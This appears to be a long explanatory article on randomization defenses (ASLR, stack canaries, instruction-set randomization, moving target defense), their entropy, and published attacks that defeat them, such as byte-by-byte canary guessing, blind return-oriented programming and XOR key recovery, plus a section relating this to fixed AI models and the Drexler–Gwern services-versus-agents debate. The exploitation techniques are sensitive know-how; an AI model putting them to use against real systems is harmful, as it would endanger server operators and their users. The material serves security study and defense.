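# Moving target defense and software diversification: what randomization can and cannot protect, in software and in AI systems

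## How randomization defends a system, and why it matters for fixed AI systems

A randomization defense chooses some detail of a computer system at random and relies on attackers not knowing the choice. Ordinary users never notice the detail, but an attack may depend on it completely. The best-known example is address space layout randomization (ASLR), which places a program's code and data at random positions in memory and comes with every major operating system. Software diversification produces many variants of a program that do the same job but differ in details an attack depends on. A moving target defense is a randomization defense that repeatedly re-randomizes the detail while the system runs.

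None of these defenses learns from opponents or pursues a goal. A randomized program is still static, meaning its rules do not change in response to opponents, even if its outputs are random. Many AI systems are static in the same sense once training ends. Their weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, stay fixed while attackers study the model and adapt. The history of software randomization can therefore help show when randomizing a fixed AI system is enough and when the system has to change in response to attacks.

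### How a memory-corruption attack works

Software randomization developed as a defense against attacks on programs written in C and C++, which leave programmers to check that data fits the space reserved for it. Most browsers, office suites and operating systems are written in these languages, as Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2014) note in their overview of such attacks.

Suppose a function reserves 64 bytes of memory, called a buffer, for a user's name. In a common layout on 64-bit machines, the buffer is followed by eight bytes of bookkeeping and then the eight-byte return address, which tells the processor where to resume when the function finishes. If the program doesn't check the name's length, an attacker can send 80 bytes. The first 64 fill the buffer, and the last eight replace the return address. When the function finishes, the processor jumps to whatever location the attacker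 put there.

In the classic attack, that location holds machine code that the attacker sent in the same input. The processor runs it because the standard computer design keeps code and data in one memory, with no hardware tag to distinguish instructions from user input, as Portland State University's *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations* explains. Operating systems later largely blocked this attack by making each page of memory writable or executable, but not both.

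Attackers then turned to code-reuse attacks, which run fragments of the program's own code in an order the attacker chooses. A fragment may be a whole library function or a gadget, which is a handful of instructions that usually ends in a return. Because of that return, an attacker can use a list of false return addresses to run gadgets one after another. Gadgets can begin in the middle of an intended instruction. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight write in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* that such fragments can form a complete programming system without any injected instructions.

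Whether the code is injected or reused, the attacker has to know where it is. Szekeres and colleagues break a hijacking into six steps: a pointer (a stored address) becomes invalid, the program uses it, this corrupts a code address, the new value matches the location of the attacker's code or gadget, the processor loads that value, and the code runs. Randomizing memory addresses leaves the bug in place and interferes only with the fourth step, matching the location. The attacker can still overwrite the return address but no longer knows what to write, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. Evans and colleagues count the crash as a success for the defense because it exposes no confidential data.

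### Identical copies and the random secret

Without randomization, attackers can learn the right address from their own copy of the program. Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, in *SoK*, call this a software monoculture. An attacker downloads the program that the victims run, probes it at leisure, and builds one exploit that works on every machine with that program. Standardization therefore saves money for attackers as well as vendors. Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer (2016), in *Moving Target Techniques*, describe the same problem with defensive software, which attackers can also analyze on their own machines until they find something that gets past it. Attackers can do the same with an AI model whose weights are downloadable.

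Randomization adds a secret that the downloaded copy does not contain. In the model that Evans and colleagues set out, the defender draws a random key k and runs a version of the service transformed by that key. On legitimate inputs the transformed version behaves like the original. On the targeted attack inputs it does something harmless, unless the attacker has built the attack for the right key. The size of the random choice in bits is its entropy: N bits means 2^N equally likely keys. If only an exact guess will do, then

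Pr(success of one blind guess) = 1 / 2^N.

With 16 bits that is one chance in 65,536, and with 32 bits one in about 4.3 billion.

The stack canary, a defense now common in compilers, is a small example. It is a random value that sits between the buffer and the return address. An overlong name has to overwrite the canary to reach the return address. The program checks the canary before it returns and stops if the value has changed. The check typically slows the program by less than 1 percent. Szekeres and colleagues describe two ways around it. Some bugs let the attacker write to the return address without touching the canary, and others reveal the canary's value, which the attacker can then write back unchanged.

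The second way around randomization is an information leak, which is any output, error, crash or timing from which the attacker can learn something about the random draw. A leak through physical or shared effects, such as how long an operation takes, is called a side channel. Each bit that leaks halves the number of keys left to try, and some leaks reveal the whole draw at once. ASLR usually shifts all the addresses in a block of memory by the same amount, so a single leaked code address reveals the rest, as Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) point out. Szekeres and colleagues regard leaks as the basic attack on every probabilistic defense.

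Attackers can also succeed with a less exact guess. If they put 127 one-byte no-op instructions before their injected code, a jump to any of 128 positions will reach it. Evans and colleagues calculate that this removes up to seven bits of entropy. A 16-bit secret would then protect no better than a 9-bit one, which has 512 possibilities.

### Drawing once and drawing again

A defender can draw the secret once, when the program starts, or replace it from time to time, which is called re-randomization. Re-randomization helps little against blind guessing. Suppose a secret has n equally likely values. If it stays fixed, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess and needs (n + 1)/2 guesses on average. If the defender redraws it after every guess, wrong guesses rule nothing out, and the average rises to n. For a 16-bit secret, this raises the average from about 32,800 guesses to 65,536, about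 the same gain as adding one bit of entropy to a fixed secret.

Redrawing helps more against an attacker who learns gradually. Evans and colleagues divide an attack into probing the service, constructing an exploit and launching it. A redraw at any point before the exploit succeeds makes the attacker's knowledge out of date. The protection therefore depends on how long the attacker needs compared with the interval between redraws. Changing a server's memory layout every night stops an attacker who needs a week to piece it together, but barely hinders one who can turn a leak into a working exploit within a second.

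There are other ways to beat a moving target. In Okhravi, Rabe and colleagues (2013), in *Survey of Cyber Moving Targets*, an attacker may

- overcome the movement, for example by injecting so many copies of the exploit that a jump to a random place finds one;
- predict it, with the help of leaked addresses;
- limit it, by filling up memory until few random positions remain;
- disable it, by pushing a bad configuration that switches the randomization off.

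### A game with k variants

A small game shows the most protection randomness can give. The defender has k variants of a program and runs one of them. The attacker has k exploits, each of which works on exactly one variant, and picks one to launch. The loss is the probability that this single attempt succeeds.

If the defender always runs the same variant and the attacker knows which, the attacker picks the matching exploit and the loss is 1. The defender can instead use a mixed strategy, which draws each action at random according to fixed probabilities. If each of the k variants has probability 1/k, every exploit succeeds with probability 1/k. No other mixture does better. The probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/k or more, and an attacker who knows the mixture will target that variant. Knowing the probabilities doesn't help the attacker against the uniform mixture, as long as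 the result of the draw stays secret. Poker programs rely on the same property when they mix bluffs with bets on strong hands.

The guarantee covers only one attempt. With ten variants and a fresh draw each time, the defender survives seven attempts with probability 0.9^7, or about 0.48, so an attacker who tries seven times is more likely than not to succeed.

Suppose the attacker also has an exploit that uses a shared weakness, a flaw present in all the variants, and works on each variant with probability 0.8. Whatever probabilities the defender assigns to the variants, this exploit succeeds with probability 0.8, because the weighted average of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8.

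| Variants in the uniform mixture | Loss when each exploit fits one variant | Loss once the shared exploit exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed and known) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.8 |

The defender can reduce the loss by changing the variants themselves, but not by adding more of the same kind or redrawing faster. Suppose the defender builds a variant that lacks the shared flaw but has a matching exploit of its own, and adds it to two or more of the old ones. If the new variant runs with probability p, its own exploit succeeds with probability p and the shared exploit with probability 0.8(1 − p). The defender does best at p = 4/9, where the two probabilities are equal and the loss falls from 0.8 to about 0.44. Removing the flaw from all the variants would bring the loss back to 1/k.

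Shared weaknesses are common in real software. An SQL injection attack puts database commands into an input field, such as a search box, and exploits the application's logic. Evans and colleagues observe that randomizing a web server's memory layout and instruction encoding does nothing to stop it. Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer find that moving an application between operating systems and processors doesn't stop it either. Even memory corruption attacks can work without relying on the randomized detail. If a program stores a buffer next to a flag marking the user as an administrator in the same record, overflowing the buffer can change the flag. The attacker needs to know only the distance between the two, which standard ASLR doesn't change.

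### Four kinds of change

Discussions of "unpredictable" or "adaptive" systems tend to run together four properties that can occur separately.

A language model that picks each next word by chance can answer the same question differently each time, but its probabilities stay the same. If a harmful request gets through once in twenty tries, an attacker who keeps asking will need twenty tries on average.

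A system that re-randomizes on a schedule is still a static system. For example, a server that draws a new memory layout every night does so whether or not anybody has attacked, and the set of possible layouts stays the same.

Randomization differs from adaptive defense, which changes in response to observed attacks. For example, a login page may block a network address after five wrong passwords, or a vendor may repair a flaw after learning of an exploit. Adaptive defense can remove a shared weakness. It is also the natural answer to an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense's design and adjusts the attack based on the system's responses.

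Finally, a system may pursue goals by planning, which means it predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses among them based on those predictions. A system can plan without updating. A chess program with fixed weights plans every move, but if it also plays without randomness, an opponent who has found a winning line can repeat it in the next game. A system can also adapt without planning, as the login page does.

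### Services and agents under attack

The distinction between updating and planning matters in a dispute about what kind of AI people will build. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that bounded services can do the work that others expect of general agents. A bounded service performs a defined task, such as translation or engineering design, with limited time and resources. The general agents he has in mind pursue open-ended goals in the world and improve themselves. He thinks a growing collection of services, including services that develop new ones, could cover the full range of tasks. Military and economic competition would then not in itself require general agents, because competitors want results, such as a car that drives or a disarmed opponent.

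Drexler expects advanced AI services to empower bad actors and also to help detect and resist them. He grants that competition will favor direct AI control of actions in missile guidance and financial trading, where speed is decisive. He thinks strategy is different because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and people usually have time to choose. To counter hostile superintelligent agents, he relies on defenders preparing before those agents arrive. The defenders would have AI systems attack and improve one another's security designs, then deploy the results with ample resources.

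His services also change over time. The deployed components stay stable while a separate development process upgrades them using the pooled experience of many copies, as makers of self-driving cars do with data from their fleets. The updating happens outside the deployed system, so the system needs no goals of its own for this.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, argues that agent AIs will win out over tool AIs. The essay defines a tool AI as one that only supplies information, which humans then decide how to use. An agent AI acts on its own and also chooses which data to learn from and how long to compute. Gwern's short proof is that an agent can always refrain from acting, so it can match any tool and sometimes beat it. The proof assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when to refrain.

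In the essay, Gwern argues that markets and military uses penalize a lack of agency. If a human accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed. Gwern also reports that in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, wins from about 2007 came increasingly from human mistakes that the opposing program exploited.

These examples contradict Drexler less than they seem to, because split-second trading is one of the cases he concedes. Neither author's examples settle the harder disagreement, which is over how much of a contest consists of split-second decisions and whether people who keep the slower decisions for themselves will lose to people who delegate them.

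A footnote in Gwern's essay comes closest to addressing a fixed system under attack. Go programs that learn only from records of human games can have serious difficulty when an opponent plays a "ladder" or mirrors their moves, because such play is too bad to appear in the records. A program's predictions may be worthless once an opponent forces it into positions unlike any in its training data. Gwern argues that an agent would do better because it would already have met such positions through exploration or adversarial training. But a program can face hostile play during training and then run with fixed weights, so the example supports training against opponents more than it supports continued learning or planning during use.

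Neither argument rests on randomization, but the game with k variants shows what role it could play. If each exploit works on only one variant of an AI service, choosing the variant secretly and at random limits the expected loss to 1/k per attempt, and the service can stay fixed. If the variants share a flaw, someone has to change them. A development process like the one Drexler describes could do that without giving the deployed service any goals, if developers notice the attack and deliver the repair before the attacker achieves their goal.

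## The random memory layout of ordinary programs

The PaX project, which develops security patches for the Linux kernel, released the first version of ASLR in 2001. OpenBSD had a version by 2004. The main Linux kernel followed in 2005, Windows Vista and Mac OS X 10.5 in 2007, and iPhones and Android phones in 2011. ASLR now runs on everything from corporate servers to phones (Ganz and Peisert, *ASLR*, 2017).

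Part of the motivation for randomizing memory layout came from worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. Shmatikov's *Address Space Layout Randomization* gives the example of Slammer, which infected 75,000 database servers with the same code. Slammer could reuse its code because the address it needed was the same on many machines.

### What moves, and by how much

PaX divides a program's memory into three areas. The first holds the program's code and data, followed by the heap, from which the program takes extra memory as it runs. The second holds shared libraries, which are collections of functions that many programs use. The third is the stack, which holds return addresses and local variables such as the 64-byte buffer in the earlier example. When a program starts, the kernel draws a random number for each area and adds it to the area's usual starting address, so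 everything in an area moves by the same amount.

On 32-bit Intel machines, PaX randomizes 16 bits of the program area's address, 16 bits of the libraries' and 24 bits of the stack's, according to its design document. A library's address has 32 bits, but the kernel allocates memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, so a library has to start at a multiple of 4,096 and the lowest 12 bits can't change. PaX also leaves the top four bits fixed, because changing them would break up the free space that programs need for large blocks of data. The remaining 16 bits allow 65,536 possible starting positions for the libraries.

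A 64-bit address allows a much larger range of random locations, but operating systems differ in how much of that range they use. The table below compares PaX's figures with Shmatikov's for Windows Vista and those that *Cybersecurity through Entropy Injection* (2025) gives for three later systems.

| System | Stack (bits) | Heap (bits) | Libraries (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaX on 32-bit Linux | 24 | 16 | 16 |
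| Windows Vista | 14 | 5 | 8 |
| Windows 10 | 19 | 24 | 19 |
| 64-bit Linux | 22 | 13 | 28 |
| macOS | 16 | 14 | 16 |

Ganz and Peisert measured entropy by attacking a test program more than 700 times on each of six systems and recording which bits of a function's address changed. They found 28 changing bits on 64-bit Debian Linux, 20 on 32-bit Debian and 15 on both versions of OpenBSD. These counts are rough. They cover only four bytes of each address, so the 64-bit systems may have more entropy than the counts show. Some of the changing bits also give the position within a page, which shifting memory by whole pages does not change.

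Faults in an implementation can reduce the entropy. In *Exploiting Linux And PaX ASLRS Weaknesses On 32 And 64 Bit Systems*, Marco Gisbert lists several such faults in Linux. One of them removed 87.5 percent of the possible positions on some AMD machines, a loss of three bits of entropy.

An attacker can also get around some of the randomness by filling memory with copies of the same data. PaX's developers calculated that 256 MB of copies would cancel the entire random shift of a memory area on a 32-bit machine. Groß (2020), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, found that about the same amount puts chosen data at a known address on an iPhone. Filling memory this way doesn't reveal where the program's code is, which the attacker must know to carry out a code-reuse attack.

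How long a program keeps a random memory layout matters as much as how many layouts were possible. In web servers such as Apache and nginx, a long-running parent process creates worker processes to handle visitors' connections. On Linux, the parent usually creates a worker by copying itself, or "forking", and the copy keeps the parent's memory layout. If a worker crashes, its replacement has the same layout. The layout changes only when the whole program is started afresh.

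Windows and Mac OS X choose new random positions for their system libraries only when the machine restarts (Bittau, Belay and colleagues, *Hacking Blind*, 2014). A program's own code moves only if its developers compiled it to run at any address, as Ubuntu's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)* also states.

### Guessing a 16-bit layout

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested PaX on an Apache web server. That version of Apache had no known buffer overflow, so they added one modeled on a flaw in an Oracle module. PaX also prevented the server from running injected code, so the attack had to reuse code from a library. Their attack needed no stack address, so they had to guess only the 16-bit library shift.

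Each guess made a worker process jump to the presumed address of a library function that pauses the program. If the guess was wrong, the worker crashed and the connection closed at once. If it was right, the connection hung for 16 seconds. The attacker then knew the shift and could calculate the address of every other function in the library. With those addresses, the attacker could use the same flaw to run a command on the server. Because replacement workers had the same layout, the attacker could try the 65,536 possibilities in order and would need 32,768 guesses on average.

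In ten trials the attack took 216 seconds on average. The fastest took 29 seconds and the slowest 810. The average implies a rate of

32,768 guesses / 216 seconds ≈ 152 guesses per second.

The rate must have varied between trials, because at 152 guesses a second the attacker would have run out of possibilities after 432 seconds.

With 28 random bits, as for libraries on 64-bit Linux, the average rises to 2^27 guesses, or about 134 million. At the same rate this takes

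2^27 / 152 ≈ 883,000 seconds,

or about ten days, with a crash at every wrong guess.

Shacham and colleagues concluded that on 32-bit machines, ASLR like PaX's did little more than slow worms slightly. They saw 64-bit machines as the most promising remedy and expected them to provide at least 40 random bits, which would take about 115 years to guess at the rate of their experiment. None of the systems in the table comes close to 40 bits, and macOS libraries have 16, the same number as PaX.

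### Did the test favor the attacker?

A developer of grsecurity, a set of Linux security patches that includes PaX, replied on the Dailydave mailing list, signing as "Brad". Eren (2004) quoted the reply there and added that exploit writers had been using the pausing trick for four years. Brad accused the researchers of choosing ideal conditions for the attack. He said they had attacked over a local network, where connections are about a hundred times faster than over the internet, and that their Apache accepted 150 connections at once, which other server programs don't. Because of what Apache's stack contained, they also hadn't needed to guess another 24 bits. He also thought they had dismissed crash detection too quickly.

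The network probably made less difference than Brad supposed. At 152 guesses a second across 150 workers, each guess occupied a worker for about one second. If the number of workers limited the speed, as Shacham and colleagues report, an internet delay of a tenth of a second would have lengthened the attack only modestly. Even if the attack had been a hundred times slower, it would have taken six hours. The 150 workers were Apache's default setting, and with a single worker the attack would have taken about nine hours.

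The 24 stack bits matter more. Shacham and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional attack of this type has to search 25 bits if it can guess the stack and library shifts separately, and 40 bits if it must guess both at once. At their rate, searching 25 bits would take about 31 hours on average, and searching 40 bits would take the 115 years mentioned above. They tested one bug in one server, which is weak evidence for their claim that the method converts any standard buffer-overflow exploit.

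Crash detection is Brad's best point. PaX's design document gives the chance of success within x guesses, against a fixed layout with N unknown bits, as

x / 2^N.

The PaX documentation notes that the defender has little control over N, the number of random bits an attacker must guess, because it depends on the bug and the attacker's skill. The defender can limit x, the number of guesses, because a wrong guess usually causes a crash that the kernel can detect. The documentation therefore recommends combining ASLR with a mechanism that reacts to crashes, though PaX didn't include one. In the Apache experiment, the workers crashed tens of thousands of times without triggering any response. If the server had been stopped after five crashes, the attacker's chance of success would have been 5/65,536, or about one in 13,000.

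Shacham and colleagues had considered making the server respond to repeated crashes and thought it would make matters worse. If the server shuts down after a few crashes, anyone who can crash it can take the site offline. They cite an estimate that Amazon lost about $180,000 for each hour of downtime. If the server tolerates nine crashes a minute, the attack still succeeds in about two and a half days on average. Blocking the attacker's network address fails when the guesses come from thousands of hijacked computers.

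Brad answered that an hour offline costs less than the theft of 100,000 credit card numbers. He added that each crash can leave a copy of the program's memory, which the administrator can use to identify the attacker's secret bug and have it fixed.

Both sides have a case, since a crash limit turns a possible break-in into a likely outage, and which is worse depends on what the server holds. But a crash limit is an adaptive defense, and without one a 16-bit secret could not withstand an attacker who could keep guessing. Most servers of the time were set up to restart their workers after a crash.

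### One leaked address

More entropy doesn't help if the attacker can learn an address. Suppose that the attacker's own copy of a library has function A at 20,480 bytes from the start and function B at 40,000 bytes. The victim's server then reveals that its function A is at address 7,340,052,480. The attacker can calculate

start of the library = 7,340,052,480 − 20,480 = 7,340,032,000

address of B = 7,340,032,000 + 40,000 = 7,340,072,000.

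An attacker who learns one address inside a library can subtract its known offset to find the library's starting address. This works whether the system chose that starting address from 65,536 possibilities or from 2^60, because the distances inside the library stay the same. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) identifies this as the weakness of coarse-grained ASLR, which moves whole regions at once. Defenses that rearrange the code within a region don't have this weakness.

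PaX randomizes the positions of the libraries and the stack separately, which limits the damage from a leak somewhat, since a library address doesn't reveal where the stack is. However, the stack is full of return addresses, so an attacker who can read part of it may also learn where the program's code is. On systems that place their libraries once per restart, a leak from one program also reveals the library addresses in all the others.

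Most leaks come from a flaw that lets an attacker read memory they shouldn't see. PaX's developers warned that bugs giving only read access, which nobody had considered serious, might help defeat ASLR. But a program can leak an address without any memory error. Project Zero's *Pointer leaks through pointer-keyed data structures* (Jann Horn, 2025) describes such a leak in Apple's software that doesn't rely on timing either.

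Horn was looking for programs that decode data from a stranger, encode it again and send it back. Apple's dictionaries, which store pairs of keys and values, could order their entries by the keys' memory addresses, so the order of the returned entries revealed information about those addresses. An attacker could combine several results to calculate the full address of one system object and find the memory region around it.

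Horn found no real service on macOS or iOS that exposed the leak, and he demonstrated it on his own test case. Apple fixed the problem in March 2025. According to HEAL Security's *Google Project Zero Details ASLR Bypass on Apple Devices Using NSDictionary*, the most robust remedy is to stop using addresses as lookup keys or to scramble them with a secret key first.

### Guessing one byte at a time

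A server can also leak its layout by crashing. Suppose an eight-byte stack canary, the random value that guards the return address, sits just after a buffer. The attacker sends an input one byte too long, which overwrites only the first byte of the canary. The worker crashes if the new byte differs from the old one; otherwise, the server replies as usual. After at most 256 tries, the attacker knows the first byte and can move on to the second.

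All eight bytes together cost at most

8 × 256 = 2,048 tries,

and half that on average. Guessing the whole value at once could take up to 2^64 tries, or about 18 billion billion. Each extra byte multiplies the cost of guessing the whole value by 256, but it adds only 256 tries to the byte-by-byte attack. The method works only if each replacement worker has the same canary as the one that crashed.

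Attackers were already guessing canaries one byte at a time. Bittau and colleagues extended this method to the return address behind the canary, which reveals where the code is. On 64-bit Linux, they put the average at 640 requests, because an attacker can predict three of the address's eight bytes and needs about 128 tries for each of the other five. At the rate of the 2004 Apache attack, 640 requests would take about four seconds, while guessing all 28 random bits together would take ten days.

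They then used crashes to attack servers whose programs they had never seen, a method they call blind return-oriented programming. Return-oriented programming means chaining gadgets through false return addresses. After reading the canary and a return address, the attacker tries other code addresses. Most of them crash the worker, but a few make it hang or keep running, and from this pattern the attacker works out what the code at each address does. Eventually the attacker has enough gadgets to make the server send its own program over the network, and can use that copy to build an ordinary code-reuse attack.

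Bittau and colleagues automated the process and tried it on three servers. The first was nginx with a real flaw from 2013, and they compiled it themselves so that no published copy would match it. The second was the MySQL database with an old flaw in its encryption library, yaSSL. A colleague wrote the third and kept both its source code and the compiled program secret.

| Target | Requests to read the stack | Requests in total | Minutes |
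|---|---|---|---|
| nginx | 846 | 2,401 | 1 |
| MySQL with yaSSL | 406 | 3,851 | 20 |
| Colleague's secret server | 1,028 | 1,950 | 5 |

MySQL took longest because it was slow to restart after each crash. Unlike the others, it also got a new canary and a new layout for its libraries each time it restarted. The attack still succeeded because this flaw let the attacker skip the canary, and because the main program had been compiled in the usual way of the time and sat at a fixed address. The attack would have failed if the developers had compiled the main program to load at a random address.

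The method has other limits. Bittau and colleagues applied it only to simple stack overflows, where the attacker can choose exactly how many bytes to overwrite. They hadn't adapted it to Windows, which has no equivalent of forking and so gives each new process a new canary and code position.

Their main advice was to start workers afresh after a crash, which makes every byte the attacker has already learned useless, and to make all code movable. They were less convinced by grsecurity's 30-second delay after a crash. Their nginx attack needed about 1,000 requests when it used knowledge of the source code, so the delay would stretch it to roughly eight hours, and the owner of a small site might not notice an attack overnight.

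Groß used crashes in a similar way against the iPhone. His attack exploited a flaw in how the phone processed iMessages, and it required knowing the position of the system libraries, which iOS picks at random from about 200,000 possibilities each time the phone restarts. The phone delays restarting a service that crashes too often, so he could risk only about one crash every ten seconds, and trying the positions one by one would have taken three to four weeks.

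But the phone sends a delivery receipt for a message only if processing the message doesn't cause a crash. Groß knew from an identical phone which parts of the library region would cause a crash and which wouldn't. He could therefore choose each test address so that either outcome ruled out about half the remaining positions. Fifteen halvings reduce 32,768 possibilities to one, and the whole search took less than five minutes.

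### What protection remains

An attacker who has one memory flaw but no leaked address has to guess the memory layout. If the layout has 28 unknown bits and the attacker can cause 100 crashes before anyone reacts, the chance of success is 100/2^28, or about one in 2.7 million. Attackers therefore usually look for a second flaw that leaks an address. Weems, Scannell and Schiller, in *Exploiting Blind Memory Corruption in Cloud Services*, describe the usual sequence against a server: the attacker uses the first flaw to reveal a pointer, prepares an input to match, and delivers it through the second flaw.

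Weems and colleagues, who look for flaws in cloud services at Google, find this sequence much harder there. A load balancer spreads requests over many machines, perhaps hundreds, each with its own memory layout. An address leaked from one machine is useless if the next request goes to another. The attacker can't tell whether an exploit failed or reached the wrong machine, and outages are among the strongest warning signs for the operator.

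Shacham and colleagues had estimated that load balancing would slow their attack only by a factor of two. The two findings are compatible because guessing whole addresses doesn't require the attacker to return to the same machine, but using a leaked address does. Despite this obstacle, Weems and colleagues built a complete attack on a Google Cloud service that scans software packages. Attackers can also avoid the problem by exploiting flaws in programs that run their code, such as JavaScript engines, because the code can find an address and use it within a single request.

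A flaw in nginx that became public in 2026 shows how much an attack can depend on a second flaw. An automated system at the security company depthfirst found the nginx flaw in code from 2008. The proof of concept in depthfirst's *NGINX Rift* takes over a server only if ASLR is off. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42945* lists the consequence with ASLR on as a denial of service, because the worker process crashes and restarts.

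That protection was incomplete. HackingPassion reports that the researchers also described a possible way to bypass ASLR by overwriting an address one byte at a time, and adds that nginx's parent-and-worker design makes repeated attempts easier. Verichains' *Two bytes to RCE* then reported an attack that works with ASLR on. The attack combines the flaw with a second flaw in the same part of nginx that leaks addresses, and it succeeds about 90 percent of the time against a fresh worker.

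## Instruction-set randomization

Instruction-set randomization hides the encoding of a program's instructions, whereas ASLR hides their location. An attacker may still inject instructions and make the processor jump to them, but the processor will not decode them as the attacker intended.

Instruction-set randomization encodes a program's instructions with a secret key and decodes each one just before it runs. Decoding restores the program's own instructions but turns injected instructions, which were never encoded, into nonsense. This usually crashes the program, whichever bug the attacker used to inject them. Two research groups presented the idea at the same conference. Kc, Keromytis and Prevelakis (2003), in *Countering Code-Injection Attacks With Instruction-Set Randomization*, designed it for a modified processor. Barrantes, Ackley and colleagues (2003), in *Randomized Instruction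 Set Emulation to Disrupt Binary Code Injection Attacks*, built a software version called RISE.

### Encoding one instruction

Both prototypes could encode with XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Applying the same key twice restores the original. On Intel processors the return instruction is the byte 11000011. With the key byte 01011010, the loader stores it as

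11000011 XOR 01011010 = 10011001,

and the processor recovers it as

10011001 XOR 01011010 = 11000011.

An attacker who doesn't know the key injects the ordinary return instruction, 11000011. The processor applies the key to it and gets 10011001, which happens to be a valid instruction that copies a number's sign into another register.

Scrambled attack code may run for a moment before it crashes, because Intel's instruction set gives a meaning to most byte patterns. Barrantes and colleagues tested how dangerous this is by scrambling one piece of attack code in 30,000 random ways. The program crashed 29,945 times and went into an apparently endless loop 55 times, and it never opened the command shell the attacker wanted. In three real attacks under RISE, fewer than five instructions ran on average before the crash. However, the 30,000 runs used a very small program. A larger one has more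 valid addresses for a stray jump to land on, so scrambled code might run longer and do subtler damage.

Kc and colleagues proposed a 32-bit key that repeats throughout the program. The operating system copies it into a special register that no program can read. They also considered shuffling the 32 bits of each instruction into one of 32! (about 2^118) possible secret orders. RISE instead gives every byte of code its own random key byte and draws new key bytes each time the program starts.

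### What the prototypes stopped and what they cost

No processor on the market could decode instructions this way, so both groups ran programs in an emulator, software that imitates a processor. In Kc and colleagues' prototype, a series of file transfers took 39 seconds instead of 29. This kind of emulator can slow programs that mostly calculate by a factor of ten to several thousand. RISE used Valgrind, a very slow debugging tool, and added about 5 percent to Valgrind's running time. RISE also needed extra memory for the key and for private copies of shared libraries.

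Barrantes and colleagues tried 14 attacks on RISE, two artificial and 12 from an attack toolkit, and all of them failed. But nine also failed under Valgrind without randomization, because emulation alone disturbed them, so only the other five are evidence that randomization stopped an attack.

Kc and colleagues called the method a safeguard of last resort, because stopping an attack still crashes the program.

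### Recovering the key from crashes and hangs

Kc and colleagues noticed that many useful Intel instructions are only two bytes long, which might let an attacker guess parts of the key separately, but they left the question for later. *Where's the FEEB?* (Sovarel, Evans and Paul, 2005) presents a working attack that guesses the key in parts, which takes fewer guesses for the same reason that guessing a stack canary byte by byte does.

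In the simplest version, the attacker injects one byte and tries different values until it decodes to a return instruction. A return lets the server carry on and send its usual reply. Most other instructions lead to a crash, which closes the connection. One of the 256 possible values must be right, and it gives away the key byte. In the example above, the attacker succeeds with 10011001 and calculates

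10011001 XOR 11000011 = 01011010.

This version rarely works in practice. The extra return leaves the stack pointer in the wrong place, so it works only if the server sends its reply before crashing.

The second version uses a two-byte instruction that jumps to itself. A right guess puts the server into an endless loop, and the connection stays open without a reply. A wrong guess usually crashes the server. Trying every pair of bytes could take 65,536 guesses, but Sovarel and colleagues reduced the number by using Intel's 16 conditional jumps, which have neighboring codes. These jumps come in pairs with opposite conditions, such as "jump if zero" and "jump if not zero", so one of each pair always jumps. The attacker can therefore find a working jump with 32 guesses for the first byte instead of 256, or 32 × 256 = 8,192 for both bytes. The attacker can then identify the jump with a few more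 guesses.

The attacker then shifts the guess by one byte and reuses the key bytes already found. Each endless loop slows the server, so after a few bytes the attacker switches to a jump back to the server's normal code. From then on, a correct guess produces a normal reply. Some wrong guesses also look right because they decode to something harmless. The attacker rules these out by testing the supposed key with instructions whose effects are known.

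Against a repeating four-byte key, the return version needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses, not counting those checks, while guessing the whole key at once could take 4.3 billion. Once attackers have the four bytes, they can encode an attack of any length.

RISE's key doesn't repeat, so the attacker needs a key byte for every byte of injected code. Sovarel and colleagues reduced that number by writing a 98-byte program that copies a longer attack, 22 bytes at a time, into the area with the known key and runs it there. About 100 key bytes are then enough to inject a worm of any length. Their jump attack gave these averages:

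| Key bytes recovered | Guesses | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,983 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 4,208 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 8,636 | 6.1 |
| 1,024 | 30,035 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 102,389 | 49 |

Finding the first two key bytes took nearly half of the guesses needed to recover 100 bytes. At every length, at least 95 percent of the trials recovered the whole key. Where the return version of the attack worked, it recovered 100 bytes in less than two minutes.

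The attack has four conditions:

- The bug must let the attacker place code at a known address. The usual padding with no-op instructions doesn't help, because the attacker can't encode a no-op without the key.
- The key must stay the same through thousands of crashes, as it can when a parent process forks its workers.
- A single known instruction must be enough to reveal the key that encoded it. This is true of XOR but not of shuffled bits.
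- The connection must stay open long enough for the attacker to tell a crash from a hang or a normal reply.

To meet these conditions, Sovarel and colleagues wrote the vulnerable server themselves, switched off ASLR and modified RISE. The original RISE resisted the attack because it draws the key for a memory location only when code there first runs. The stack normally holds no code, so each worker drew its own key for the injected bytes. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the short repeating key than against RISE, although the researchers didn't attack Kc and colleagues' prototype directly. Barrantes and Weiss later reported in *Known/Chosen Key Attacks against Software Instruction Set Randomization* (2006) that RISE was vulnerable to some other kinds of guessing and to attacks on its own data.

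### How often the key has to change

Sovarel and colleagues suggested drawing a new key after every crash, which would wipe out the attacker's partial progress.

Evans and colleagues modeled this with a four-byte key that the attacker guesses one byte at a time. Suppose the defender redraws the key after every m guesses. The attacker has to find all four bytes within those m guesses. For the values of m below, their assumptions give this a probability of

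C(m, 4) / 256^4,

where C(m, 4) is the number of ways to choose which four of the m guesses are the right ones. The table converts this into average times at 24 guesses a second, roughly the rate of the 100-byte attack above.

| Guesses between redraws | Average guesses needed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No redraw | 514 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 110,000 | 76 minutes |
| 25 | 8.5 million | 4 days |
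| 4 | 17 billion | 23 years |

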